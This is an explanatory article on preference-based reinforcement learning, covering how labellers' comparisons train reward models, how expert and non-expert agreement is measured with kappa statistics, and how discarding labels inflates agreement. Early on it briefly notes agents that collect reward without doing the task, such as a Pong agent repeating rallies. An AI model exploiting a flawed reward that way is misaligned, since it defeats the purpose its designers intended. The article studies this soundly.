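# Expert and non-expert disagreement in the preference labels that train agents, and what discarding labels does to learning

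## How do people's comparisons train an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a physics simulation of a robot, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training gradually adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Someone has to write the function that computes the reward, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for a backflip or considerate driving. An agent trained on a slightly wrong function often learns to collect reward without doing the task.

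Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward function with people's comparisons. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour, called segments, and chooses the better one. That choice is a preference label. A second program learns from the labels to score behaviour, and the agent trains on the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. It later became a standard way to train language models, under the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls preference data the engine of that training. The people who give the labels, experts and non-experts alike, often disagree, and researchers discard some of the labels. How disagreement and discarding affect the agent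 depends on how training uses each label.

Most later work builds on the method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari game players without letting the agents see the true reward or the score. Most of the labels came from contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm and who took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair. With 700 labels per task, the robots came close to agents trained on the true reward. The Atari players used 5,500 labels per game, with more mixed results. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, which made the method practical. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a one-legged robot that learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of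 a person's time, while the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that most methods in the field still follow the 2017 framework closely, adding only ways to reduce the number of labels needed or to train the policy better.

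### The training loop

1. The agent acts, and the software records what it does. At first the policy is random. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robot comparisons from this flailing stage, to give the scoring program something to start from.
2. The software picks pairs of segments from the recordings. In the 2017 system each segment lasted one to two seconds. The system usually kept three scoring programs side by side, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. (This was a crude rule, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.)
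3. A labeller, meaning anyone who gives preference labels, watches both segments and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
4. Training fits the reward model to the labels collected so far. The reward model is the scoring program, a neural network that gives each step of behaviour a number.
5. The policy trains on those numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if they were the true reward.
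6. The changed policy behaves in new ways, the software draws new pairs from the new behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

In practice these steps run at the same time, so the agent never waits for a person. Repeating them matters, because when Christiano and colleagues used only labels gathered at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

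A common variant goes through the steps only once. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) and *Preference Transformer* (2023) both start from a fixed collection of recordings, collect labels on pairs from it, fit a reward model, and then train a policy on the recordings without collecting more labels. This makes experiments much easier to repeat, but no later round of labels can correct mistakes in the first.

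Step 3 does not need a person either. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that processes both images and text gives the labels, and the other steps are unchanged.

### From a label to a reward

A label contains no reward, only a choice. To get from one to the other, the learner needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward over segment A. The chance that a labeller prefers A to B is then

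$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta R(A)}}{e^{\beta R(A)} + e^{\beta R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The probability that a labeller prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference in their total rewards, just as the Elo system predicts who will win a chess game from the difference in the players' ratings. The constant β is the reliability parameter (many papers call it "rationality"). In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a labeller with β = 0 picks either segment with equal probability, and as β goes to infinity the labeller always picks the one with the higher total.

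The reward model starts with poor guesses of R, and training improves them by reducing the cross-entropy loss. Store the label as a pair of numbers (y_A, y_B), with (1, 0) for "A is better" and (0, 1) for "B is better". The loss on one label is

$$L = -\left[\,y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

This is small when the model gave the actual answer a high probability and large when it did not. Suppose that A has a total reward of 5 and B a total of 4, so that A is the "right" answer:

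| β | Chance of the right label | Loss on a right label | Loss on a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

At β = 1, when the two scores differ by 1, a wrong label adds about four times as much loss as a right one. But the slope of the loss determines how much each label moves the reward model, and the slopes differ by a smaller ratio. Each right label widens the gap between the scores with a force of 0.27, and each wrong label narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 labels in 100 favour A, these forces cancel and the gap settles at 1, its correct value.

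The model predicts 27 wrong labels in every 100, and their frequency indicates how much better A is, so not every wrong label is harmful. If all 100 labels favoured A, the pushes would never balance, and the gap would grow until something else stopped it, usually a penalty on large network weights. The model also predicts a lot of disagreement between people who want exactly the same thing. Two labellers with the same reward function, both with β = 1 and with independent errors, would give the same answer on this pair only 61% of the time.

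In this formula, β and the reward gap appear only as a product. Suppose the true gap is 1 and a labeller with β = 0.2 gives the right label 55% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 can explain those labels equally well with a gap of 0.2. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the usual practice is to leave β at 1, and it can't be recovered from the labels alone without a known reward function to calibrate against. If every label is equally unreliable, this does little harm, because it shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the scores to a fixed spread anyway. It is a bigger problem when some labellers are more reliable than others. *PrefMoE* (2026) observes that existing methods typically fit a single reward model to everybody's labels, as though all labellers shared one structure of preferences. A careful labeller's labels then count the same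 as a careless one's. The formula also makes no distinction between a labeller who sincerely thinks B is better and one who keeps making mistakes about A.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the pair is, because people sometimes hit the wrong key even on easy questions. In the example, this lowers the chance of the right label only from 73% to 71%. The allowance matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 5, a single wrong label produces a loss of 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 with the allowance. The loss with the allowance can never exceed 3.0, which limits how much one slip on an easy pair can distort the reward model.

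### Ties and skips

Instead of choosing a clip, the contractors in 2017 could click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" if they did not understand what was going on or found the clip hard to evaluate. For a task in which a cart balances a pendulum, their instructions said to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", when it had swung off the edge of the screen.

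A tie is recorded in the data as (0.5, 0.5). With that label, the loss is 0.81 for two segments with scores of 5 and 4, and 0.69, the lowest possible value, for two segments with equal scores. A tie is therefore informative, because training on it pulls the two scores together. The label is also something of a workaround, because the Bradley-Terry formula has only two outcomes and, unlike some other models of choice, gives a tie no probability of its own.

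A skip ("can't tell") takes the labeller's time but has no such encoding. The loss needs two numbers that add up to 1, and any such pair represents a judgement about which segment is better and how certain that is. Storing a skip as (0.5, 0.5) would train the reward model to treat the segments as equally good, which is not what the labeller meant. Christiano and colleagues therefore left these comparisons out of their database, and Lee and colleagues also discard them. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* records "no preference" as −1, which the cross-entropy loss cannot use directly.

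Simulated skips need not resemble human ones. Since real labels are expensive, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that imitates a labeller. It calls a tie when the two segments' total rewards are close, and it skips a pair when neither total reaches a minimum, which means both behaviours are bad. A contractor answers "can't tell" when they can't follow a pair, and the behaviour in it may be excellent. An experiment that drops the program's skips therefore removes different data from one that drops people's.

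### Who counts as an expert

Researchers use "expert" for at least four kinds of judge: the researcher who set the task, a specialist in the domain, a trained labeller, and a program. "Non-experts disagree with experts" means something different in each case, and none of these judges is a perfect standard.

The expert is very often the researcher who set the task. *Preference Transformer* took its labels from "domain experts (authors)", and Yuan and colleagues also write "experts (authors)". In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, the "domain expert" who compared 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander was one of the authors. Christiano and colleagues studied feedback from non-experts, but one author labelled two of the eight robot tasks for lack of time, and the authors gave all the feedback for the new behaviours, including the backflip. A researcher knows what the task was supposed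 to be, but also knows the algorithm and hopes for a certain result. Researchers on the same project may also disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite language-model projects in which the researchers disagreed with each other on a substantial share of comparisons.

A specialist in the domain, such as a driving instructor who judges an automated car, may know things the researcher doesn't. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, define expertise as the ability to assess behaviour reliably according to one's own underlying preferences. Expertise corresponds to a high β in the formula, and they let β vary from one query to the next because a specialist may be reliable on one part of a task and no better than anyone else on another. Their definition leaves open whether the agent should follow the specialist's preferences. In driving, for example, Knox, Allievi and colleagues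 (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car behaves, and the weight each deserves changes with the place and the vehicle. Specialist knowledge can also be of no use in judging a short clip. Even a roboticist cannot see torque in a video, for instance. The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques at the joints, which Christiano and colleagues removed because a person watching the video could not see them.

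Trained labellers start as non-experts and get instructions, practice and checks. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 paid workers, none with experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. They gave the workers five worked examples per task with detailed analysis, compared the workers' answers with a small set they had labelled themselves, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. This probably removes careless work, but the remaining labels agree with the researchers' own partly because they were selected for agreeing, so they are weak evidence that the researchers were right. The line between "trained" and "non-expert" is also blurry. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari contractors to play each game for five minutes first, and gave them a guide to good and bad play, including how to break a tie between two robots in the walking tasks.

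The last of the four is a scripted teacher, a program that adds up a hand-written reward over each segment and prefers the one with the higher total. Yuan and colleagues, who served as the human experts in their own paper, write there that scripted labels "can be considered as expert labels". Scripted teachers are free, instant and perfectly consistent. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, note that most robotics research on preferences still uses them in place of people because of cost. Some researchers add artificial mistakes to make the labels more like a person's. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, alters 16% of the labels in one setting and 28% in another.

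A teacher that never errs gives the same label whether two segments' reward totals are 5 and 4 or 5 and 0, so its labels don't directly show the size of the gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, that information comes from how often labellers make mistakes. Scripted teachers also miss things that people notice. In a maze task from *Preference Transformer*, people considered which way the robot was heading, while the scripted teacher only summed the reward within each segment and preferred the wrong one. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one existing method did markedly worse on scripted labels than on human ones, and warned against treating the two as interchangeable.

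A scripted teacher also depends on its reward function, which somebody had to write. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and devised eight sanity checks for their reward functions. One check tests whether the function ranks two drives the way people would when people all agree. Most of the functions failed the first three checks, and on some tests every function failed. One function penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In a small experiment, Muslimani and colleagues asked eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune eight reward weights until the function matched one person's preferences about landing a spacecraft. Five of them worked without a score for how well their function matched those preferences. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, but agents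 trained on their functions touched down on the landing pad in only 20% of attempts. For the six who had the score, the figure was 63%. A scripted teacher built on any of the poor functions would have labelled every pair consistently, but many of them wrongly.

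## How are disagreement and discarded labels measured?

A researcher can compare an expert with a non-expert only on pairs of segments that both have labelled. Raw agreement is the share of those pairs on which the two give the same answer. If they label 100 pairs and choose the same segment in 78 of them, raw agreement is 78%. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, because two people who clicked at random would still agree on about 50 pairs.

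People agree by chance more often when they have fewer answers to choose from. In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), three people judged what language-model agents did in risky situations. They gave the same answer 78% of the time when sorting actions into six types and 89% of the time when choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". Correcting for chance nearly closes that gap, giving scores of 0.73 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 20% agreement on the six types and 54% on the safe-or-unsafe question.

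### Cohen's kappa

The usual correction for two labellers is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_{c} p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here p_o is raw agreement and p_e is chance agreement. For each possible answer, the share of pairs on which labeller 1 gives that answer is multiplied by the same share for labeller 2, and p_e is the sum of these products. It is how often the two would agree if they gave each answer as often as they do now but without looking at the pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. When both labellers choose "left" half the time, p_e is 50% and kappa is 2p_o − 1, so 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56.

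Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one answer is much more common than the others. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) compares two programs that flag controversial questions before they reach a chatbot. The programs gave the same answer on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. One program flagged 1% of the questions and the other 13%, so they would have agreed on 86% by chance. Kappa is the better guide here, because both programs flagged only 64 of the 1,075 questions that at least one of them flagged.

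In other cases a low kappa is harder to defend. Two raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) agreed on 13 of 14 items, but their kappa was 0. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same score, because chance agreement then equals observed agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for raters who gave the same score on 79% of items and never differed by more than one point.

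Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites the defence that high reliability is very hard to achieve when the items barely differ. Fourteen nearly identical items are a poor test of whether two raters can tell good from bad. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine alternatives, most of which differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. One sets chance agreement at 50% for any two-answer question, and its critics object that the result is only raw agreement on a different scale.

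For preference labels, kappa depends partly on how the researcher records the answers. Suppose every pair shows a new agent beside an old one, and two labellers each prefer the new agent in 95% of pairs and agree on 92%. If their answers are recorded as "new" and "old", chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.16. If the sides are shuffled and the same answers are recorded as "left" and "right", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. The low value reflects how rarely the labellers agree on which pairs the old agent won, while the high value reflects how often they agree on the winner. A study that reports kappa should therefore also give raw agreement and the share of each answer. Shuffling the sides doesn't address ties, which could be common enough to lower kappa in the 2017 pendulum task, for instance.

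Textbooks often use fixed thresholds to judge kappa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, calls values above 0.6 generally acceptable and those above 0.8 strong. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, argue that such thresholds make little sense for crowd workers with varied backgrounds and training, especially on subjective questions. They put typical values for evaluations of users' preferences at 0.3 to 0.5, so a kappa of 0.4 between two non-experts is ordinary by that standard.

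### Many labellers and graded answers

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of labellers. If n people label pair i, and n_ij of them give answer j, the agreement on that pair is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

P_i is the chance that two labellers drawn at random from the n who labelled item i gave the same answer. Fleiss' kappa replaces p_o, the observed agreement, with the average of P_i over all items. It calculates chance agreement by squaring each answer's share of all the labels and adding the squares.

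In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), 50 people labelled each pair of clips of a simulated walking robot. If 40 prefer the left clip and 10 the right, the majority is 80%, but two randomly chosen labellers agree only 67% of the time. Metcalf and colleagues also scored each pair from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and a 40–10 split scores 0.40. (They print the scaling constant, √2 − 1, as a multiplier, which would cap the score at 0.17. Dividing by it gives the range they describe.) The same vote can therefore be reported as 80%, 67% or 0.40, so readers need to know which measure a study uses.

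The Fleiss formula requires the same number of labels on every pair, and it treats the labellers as interchangeable. Krippendorff's alpha, which Shang and colleagues used, can be calculated when labels are missing. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) defines it as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, and recommends it when not every labeller labels every item. But alpha doesn't account for why labels are missing, so if people skip the pairs they find hard, it measures agreement on the pairs they find easy.

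Some studies also ask how much better one option is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had people compare two chatbot answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), without a 0. On such a scale ordinary kappa counts 2 against 3 as a complete disagreement, as bad as −3 against 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

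where o_ij is the observed share of pairs that get grade i from one labeller and j from the other, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. Suppose that two labellers always prefer the same answer, with each side winning half the time, but one only ever says "much better" and the other only "slightly better". They agree on the direction in 100% of pairs. Ordinary kappa on the grades is 0, and weighted kappa is 0.6.

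The squared weights have a drawback for anyone who trains a reward model. A difference between 1 and 3 counts for 4, and so does a difference between −1 and 1, even though the labellers agree on which answer is better in the first case and contradict each other in the second. (Software that numbers the six grades consecutively counts the contradiction as only 1.) The standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of each preference, so the relevant measure is agreement on direction. Weighted kappa can be high even when labellers reverse each other on many close pairs.

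### Comparing experts with non-experts

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that experts find it 95% of the time and non-experts 75% of the time, and that everyone errs independently. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b):

- two experts: 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%
- an expert and a non-expert: 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%
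- two non-experts: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

Readers who see only the 72.5% rate between the two groups can't tell whether non-experts want something different from experts. In this example both groups want exactly the same thing, and non-experts agree with experts more often than with each other. Readers need the agreement rates within each group to see that.

Wong and colleagues turned this comparison into a formula. They compute a kappa from pairs of labels in which one label comes from each group, and divide it by the geometric mean of the two groups' internal kappas:

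$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_{\text{experts}}}\,\sqrt{\kappa_{\text{non-experts}}}}$$

In the example, the kappas are 0.45 between the groups, 0.81 among experts and 0.25 among non-experts, so the result is 0.45 / (√0.81 × √0.25) = 0.45 / (0.9 × 0.5) = 1. This means that disagreement within the groups accounts for all the disagreement between them.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. Tian and colleagues point out that people who rate the same cases tend to have correlated judgements, which earlier simulations of these statistics ignored. Non-experts who watch the same clip from the same misleading camera angle will probably make the same mistake. The table keeps experts at 95% accuracy overall and changes the rest:

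| Situation | Two experts | Expert and non-expert | Two non-experts | Normalised kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard, independent errors | 90.5% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| Same standard, all errors fall on the harder half of the pairs | 91% | 75% | 75% | 0.78 |
| Same standard, non-experts all get the same 25% of pairs wrong | 90.5% | 72.5% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Non-experts are as careful as experts, but want something else on 22% of pairs | 90.5% | 72.5% | 90.5% | 0.56 |

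Three of the four situations have the same rate of agreement between experts and non-experts. The agreement rates within each group distinguish independent errors from the other situations. They can't distinguish a shared mistake from a real difference in preferences, because in both cases the non-experts agree with each other and contradict the experts. Telling those apart requires evidence from outside the labels, such as how labellers explain their choices or whether they change their minds after seeing the clip from another angle. If experts share the mistake too, every agreement rate goes up and a researcher can't detect the mistake from the statistics.

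Pooling the groups hides even the differences that within-group agreement rates can show. In a panel of two experts and eight non-experts from the independent-errors example, average agreement is 67%, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33. Neither figure reveals that two of the labellers are more careful than the rest.

Measured agreement also depends on whether a study compares individuals or majorities. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for measuring disagreement within and between groups, includes a "voting agreement" measure that compares each group's most popular answers. In the independent-errors example, the majority of five non-experts is right 90% of the time and agrees with a single expert on 86% of pairs, whereas one non-expert agrees with the expert on 72.5%. Agreement rises because the non-experts' errors partly cancel, even though no individual is more accurate. Errors that they all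 shared would not cancel.

Another useful baseline is how often people agree with themselves. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, asked 42 people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, and showed each person ten of the pairs again. With an ordinary interface, people repeated their own answer 79% of the time. With one that highlighted the differences between the videos, they did so 89% of the time. Two different people with the same standard and the same independent error rate would also agree about 79% of the time, so a study that finds 79% agreement between labellers in such a task has little reason to suspect a difference in values. (Some people may have remembered their earlier answer, which would make 79% a little too high.)

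### The rules for discarding labels

All of these statistics describe the labels that are left once researchers have discarded some. The rules differ in how much they take out at a time:

| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The labeller skips the pair | One label, or the pair if nobody else labelled it |
| Most labellers skip the pair | The pair, including the labels of those who did choose |
| Time runs out | One label, or the pair if nobody else labelled it |
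| The labeller fails a control question | The person, with all their labels |
| The labeller scores too low against expert labels | The person, or one batch of their labels |
| The labeller agrees too little with other labellers | The person, with all their labels |
| The answer is a tie, or the answers average out to one | One label in the first case, the pair in the second |
| The labellers disagree too much | The outlying labels, or the pair |

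Small differences in how a discard rule is worded can change which pairs are dropped. Metcalf and colleagues dropped a pair when "cannot tell" was the majority answer among 50 people, which removed at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped a pair if even one of its three to five labellers answered "neither response is valid". The majority rule can keep a pair that 20 people could not judge, whereas the one-vote rule can drop a pair because of one labeller's answer even if the other four did not give it. A time limit has a similar effect to a skip, since hard pairs presumably take longer, but the labeller does not choose to abstain.

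Control questions are meant to catch people who aren't paying attention. Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people for a survey and excluded the 6 who failed one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, favour control questions whose answers nobody could reasonably dispute, because these catch careless people without penalising honest disagreement. Yuan and colleagues required their crowd workers to reach a threshold of accuracy against expert labels. If a test like this includes debatable pairs, it removes people for disagreeing with the experts. It also lets some careless people through, since someone who flips a coin matches at least 8 of 10 expert labels about 5% of the time. Because that person would look at least 80% accurate on those ten pairs, a researcher who wants to know how good the remaining labellers are has to test them on new pairs.

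Screening people by their agreement with each other is even riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tests several spam filters, including one that scores each labeller by their average kappa with everyone else and removes the lowest scorers. It concludes that spam filtering distorts the distribution of labels. For example, ten labellers might make no mistakes by their own standards, but seven prefer a cautious robot and three a fast one, and the two groups disagree on 40% of pairs. The average kappa would be 0.73 for a member of the majority and 0.38 for a member of the minority. A cut-off of 0.5 would remove all three labellers who prefer the fast robot and raise agreement from 81% to 100%.

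A pair can also count as a tie when no labeller called it one. The labellers in *HelpSteer2-Preference* could not choose a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to stop them from staying neutral. The researchers averaged three grades per pair, rounded the average to the nearest whole number, and discarded the pair if the result was 0. Grades of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the pair would be discarded as a tie even though two of the three labellers preferred the first answer.

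To show the effect of such rules, a study has to report how many labels, pairs and people it collected and how many of each every rule removed. The shares removed can differ widely. A crowd project may let one person give thousands of labels, so excluding 7% of the people could remove 1% of the labels or half of them. The dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024) lost about 10% of its samples in a final check for disagreement, but its makers and their contractor excluded about half of all individual annotations in total.

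The shares should also be separate for experts and non-experts, and ideally for each labeller, since people differ greatly in how readily they skip. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined a large collection of emotion labels for text, in which labellers could mark an example as "very unclear". They did so 1.6% of the time overall, but individual rates ranged from 0 to about 13% among those who had labelled at least 100 examples. Öhman and colleagues also warn against merging three things that look alike in a spreadsheet: a judgement that no emotion is present, a statement that the labeller can't tell, and a blank. For a pair of clips, the equivalents are a tie, a skip and a pair the labeller never reached.

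### How discarding raises agreement

Letting labellers skip hard pairs can raise measured agreement without improving their judgement. Suppose that two labellers compare 100 pairs. They agree on 63 of the 70 clear pairs (90%) and 15 of the 30 hard ones (50%, no better than chance), so raw agreement is 78% and kappa, with chance at 50%, is 0.56. If they skip 24 of the hard pairs, they agree on 63 clear pairs and 3 hard ones out of the remaining 76, which raises raw agreement to 87% and kappa to 0.74. On the usual verbal scale, their agreement goes from "moderate" to "substantial".

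The agreement figure for the same session changes if the researcher counts skipped pairs. It is 90% if both labellers skipped the same 24 pairs and the researcher counts matching skips as agreement. It is 66% if only one of them skipped each pair and the researcher counts that as disagreement. Agreement would also have fallen between 66% and 90% if the labellers had been forced to choose on every pair. Readers need the discard rate to calculate this range and to tell whether the 87% reflects the labellers or the pairs.

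Skipping distorts comparisons between groups even more if only one group does it. Suppose experts and non-experts are equally accurate, with the agreement rates above, but only the experts skip the 24 hard pairs. Experts and non-experts then agree on 87% of the 76 remaining pairs, while non-experts agree with each other on 78% of all 100. Non-experts therefore appear to agree with experts more than with each other, as in the earlier example where experts really were more accurate. Computing all the rates on the same pairs fixes this.

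*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports agreement at each stage of filtering. The raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the pairs whose labels averaged out to 0, 22% of the remainder, raised it to 0.878. In total, the filtering removed about 30% of the pairs, as well as up to two of the five labels on some of the remaining pairs.

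Wang and colleagues took the rise from 0.489 to 0.843 as a sign that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. It does improve agreement, but it would do so even if the labels were random. If five people chose between "left" and "right" by flipping coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three most similar labels would give 100% agreement on every pair. With six grades the effect is weaker, but agreement still rises. The increase therefore can't show how much of the discarded disagreement came from carelessness. Neither can the 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which Wang and colleagues credit to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering together.

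Discarding passages that one annotator left blank can raise measured agreement even between the other annotators, whose labels are unchanged. In a second dataset that Öhman and colleagues studied, three research assistants labelled the emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, but one of them labelled only 184. The other two agreed more on those 184 passages, with an overlap score of 0.49, than on the whole book, where the score was 0.38. The passages that one assistant left blank seem to have been harder for the other two as well. Öhman and colleagues don't call the higher score a corrected one, because it describes a different and probably easier set of passages.

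## How often do experts and non-experts disagree about a robot's or game agent's behaviour?

On one simulated driving task, crowd workers gave the same answers as experts 98% of the time, with the help of worked examples and a filter that removed inaccurate labels. Yuan and colleagues set the standard by labelling 300 clips of a car turning left at a junction. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips under each of three conditions: with only a written description of the task, with five worked examples and the researchers' analysis added, and with a further filter that discarded labels below an accuracy threshold. Yuan and colleagues report that each addition improved accuracy significantly, but their text gives a number only for the third condition. The first would be a better guide to how far untrained people differ from experts.

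The filter would raise agreement even if no worker improved. If the five workers matched the experts on 98, 98, 98, 80 and 76 clips out of 100, their average agreement would be 90%. A 90% threshold would remove the last two workers' labels, raising agreement to 98% but discarding 40% of the labels. Yuan and colleagues report neither their threshold nor the share of labels they discarded, so readers can't work out how much of the reported gain came from the filter. Some of it may reflect better labelling, because the researchers also checked labels during collection and improved the task descriptions when they noticed common problems.

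The test was also small. If each of the five workers gave 100 labels with the filter on, 98% agreement means ten disagreements. If they all saw the same clips, two hard ones could account for all ten. It is unclear whether the same five people went through all three conditions. If they did, practice alone could have made them better.

The workers were not experts in reinforcement learning or robotics. But they were 18 to 45 years old and came from a range of professions, so many of them probably drive and may know as much as a researcher about turning left.

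### Rules that leave little to judge

The workers also had precise rules. A car that reached the finish beat one that did not, and a car that crashed or left the road lost to one that did neither. If neither rule decided it, the car with the higher average speed won, though workers could call a tie if the speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Anyone who applied these rules correctly would agree with the experts, whatever they thought of the driving, so the 98% measures how well people followed the experts' standard. Agreement might have been much lower if Yuan and colleagues had asked which car drove better.

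The speed rule is hard to apply by eye. Cars that Yuan and colleagues trained on this task averaged about 10 metres per second, and a clip in their driving dataset lasts five seconds. At the limit for a tie, one car travels 50 metres and the other 51. Two careful people could easily disagree on such a pair, so either close pairs were rare, or the workers had help reading the speeds, or the filter removed many workers who got close pairs wrong.

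Other tasks in the project leave more to judgement. On a straight road, the rules favour a car that is more than 3 metres per second faster, then a car that keeps to the target lane, and they allow a tie if the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. They don't cover two cars that both keep to the lane and differ in speed by 1 metre per second. Workers also had to decide whether a walking robot was "walking abnormally", and which of two equally deep nails a robot hand had hammered in more smoothly. Agreement is probably lower on these tasks, but Yuan and colleagues report a comparison with expert labels for only one of the project's 30 tasks, the left turn.

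Their main dataset also doesn't separate ties from skips. Workers could choose "left", "right" or "equal", and the instructions allowed them to choose "equal" if they couldn't decide. An expert who sees two equally good turns and a worker who can't follow either would therefore count as agreeing.

### Experts against scripted teachers

*Preference Transformer* compares human experts with a scripted teacher that uses each task's hand-written reward. The experts were the researchers, who knew robotics, reinforcement learning and the tasks. They did the labelling because crowd workers' labels can be noisy and training people to give better ones takes substantial effort. They judged three-second clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, one-legged and two-legged robots moving forwards, and a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can. Each set of recordings supplied between 100 and 1,000 pairs of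 clips.

The paper calls the disagreement rates "quite high across all tasks" and plots them in a chart, but gives no numbers in the text. It attributes the disagreement to the script not accounting for the context of a robot's behaviour. In one maze example, the script labelled the robot closer to the goal as better even though that robot had flipped over, while the human teacher preferred the other robot. In another example, the script did not account for a walking robot's fall.

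The researchers had already told the teacher how to judge cases like these. The teacher was to mark down a robot that was about to fall or was walking abnormally, even if it had travelled further. In the maze, the teacher was to rank a fallen robot lower even if it was closer to the goal. The walking robot's reward combines forward speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty for effort, so over three seconds a fast stumble can outscore a slow, steady walk. When it does, a person who follows the instructions and a script that adds up the reward will always disagree, even though each applies its own standard correctly.

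A similar case arises in the driving tasks, where Yuan and colleagues wrote a reward function that gives points for distance travelled and adds 0.3 points for every step the car spends in the correct lane. Suppose two cars have turned left but have not yet reached the finish. One is in the correct lane, and the other is in the neighbouring lane and 1 metre per second faster. Over a 50-step clip, the first car earns 15 points for its lane, while the second gains at most 5 points for the extra distance, so a scripted teacher would prefer the first. A careful crowd worker would prefer the second, because the workers' rules for the left turn don't mention lanes until a car reaches the finish.

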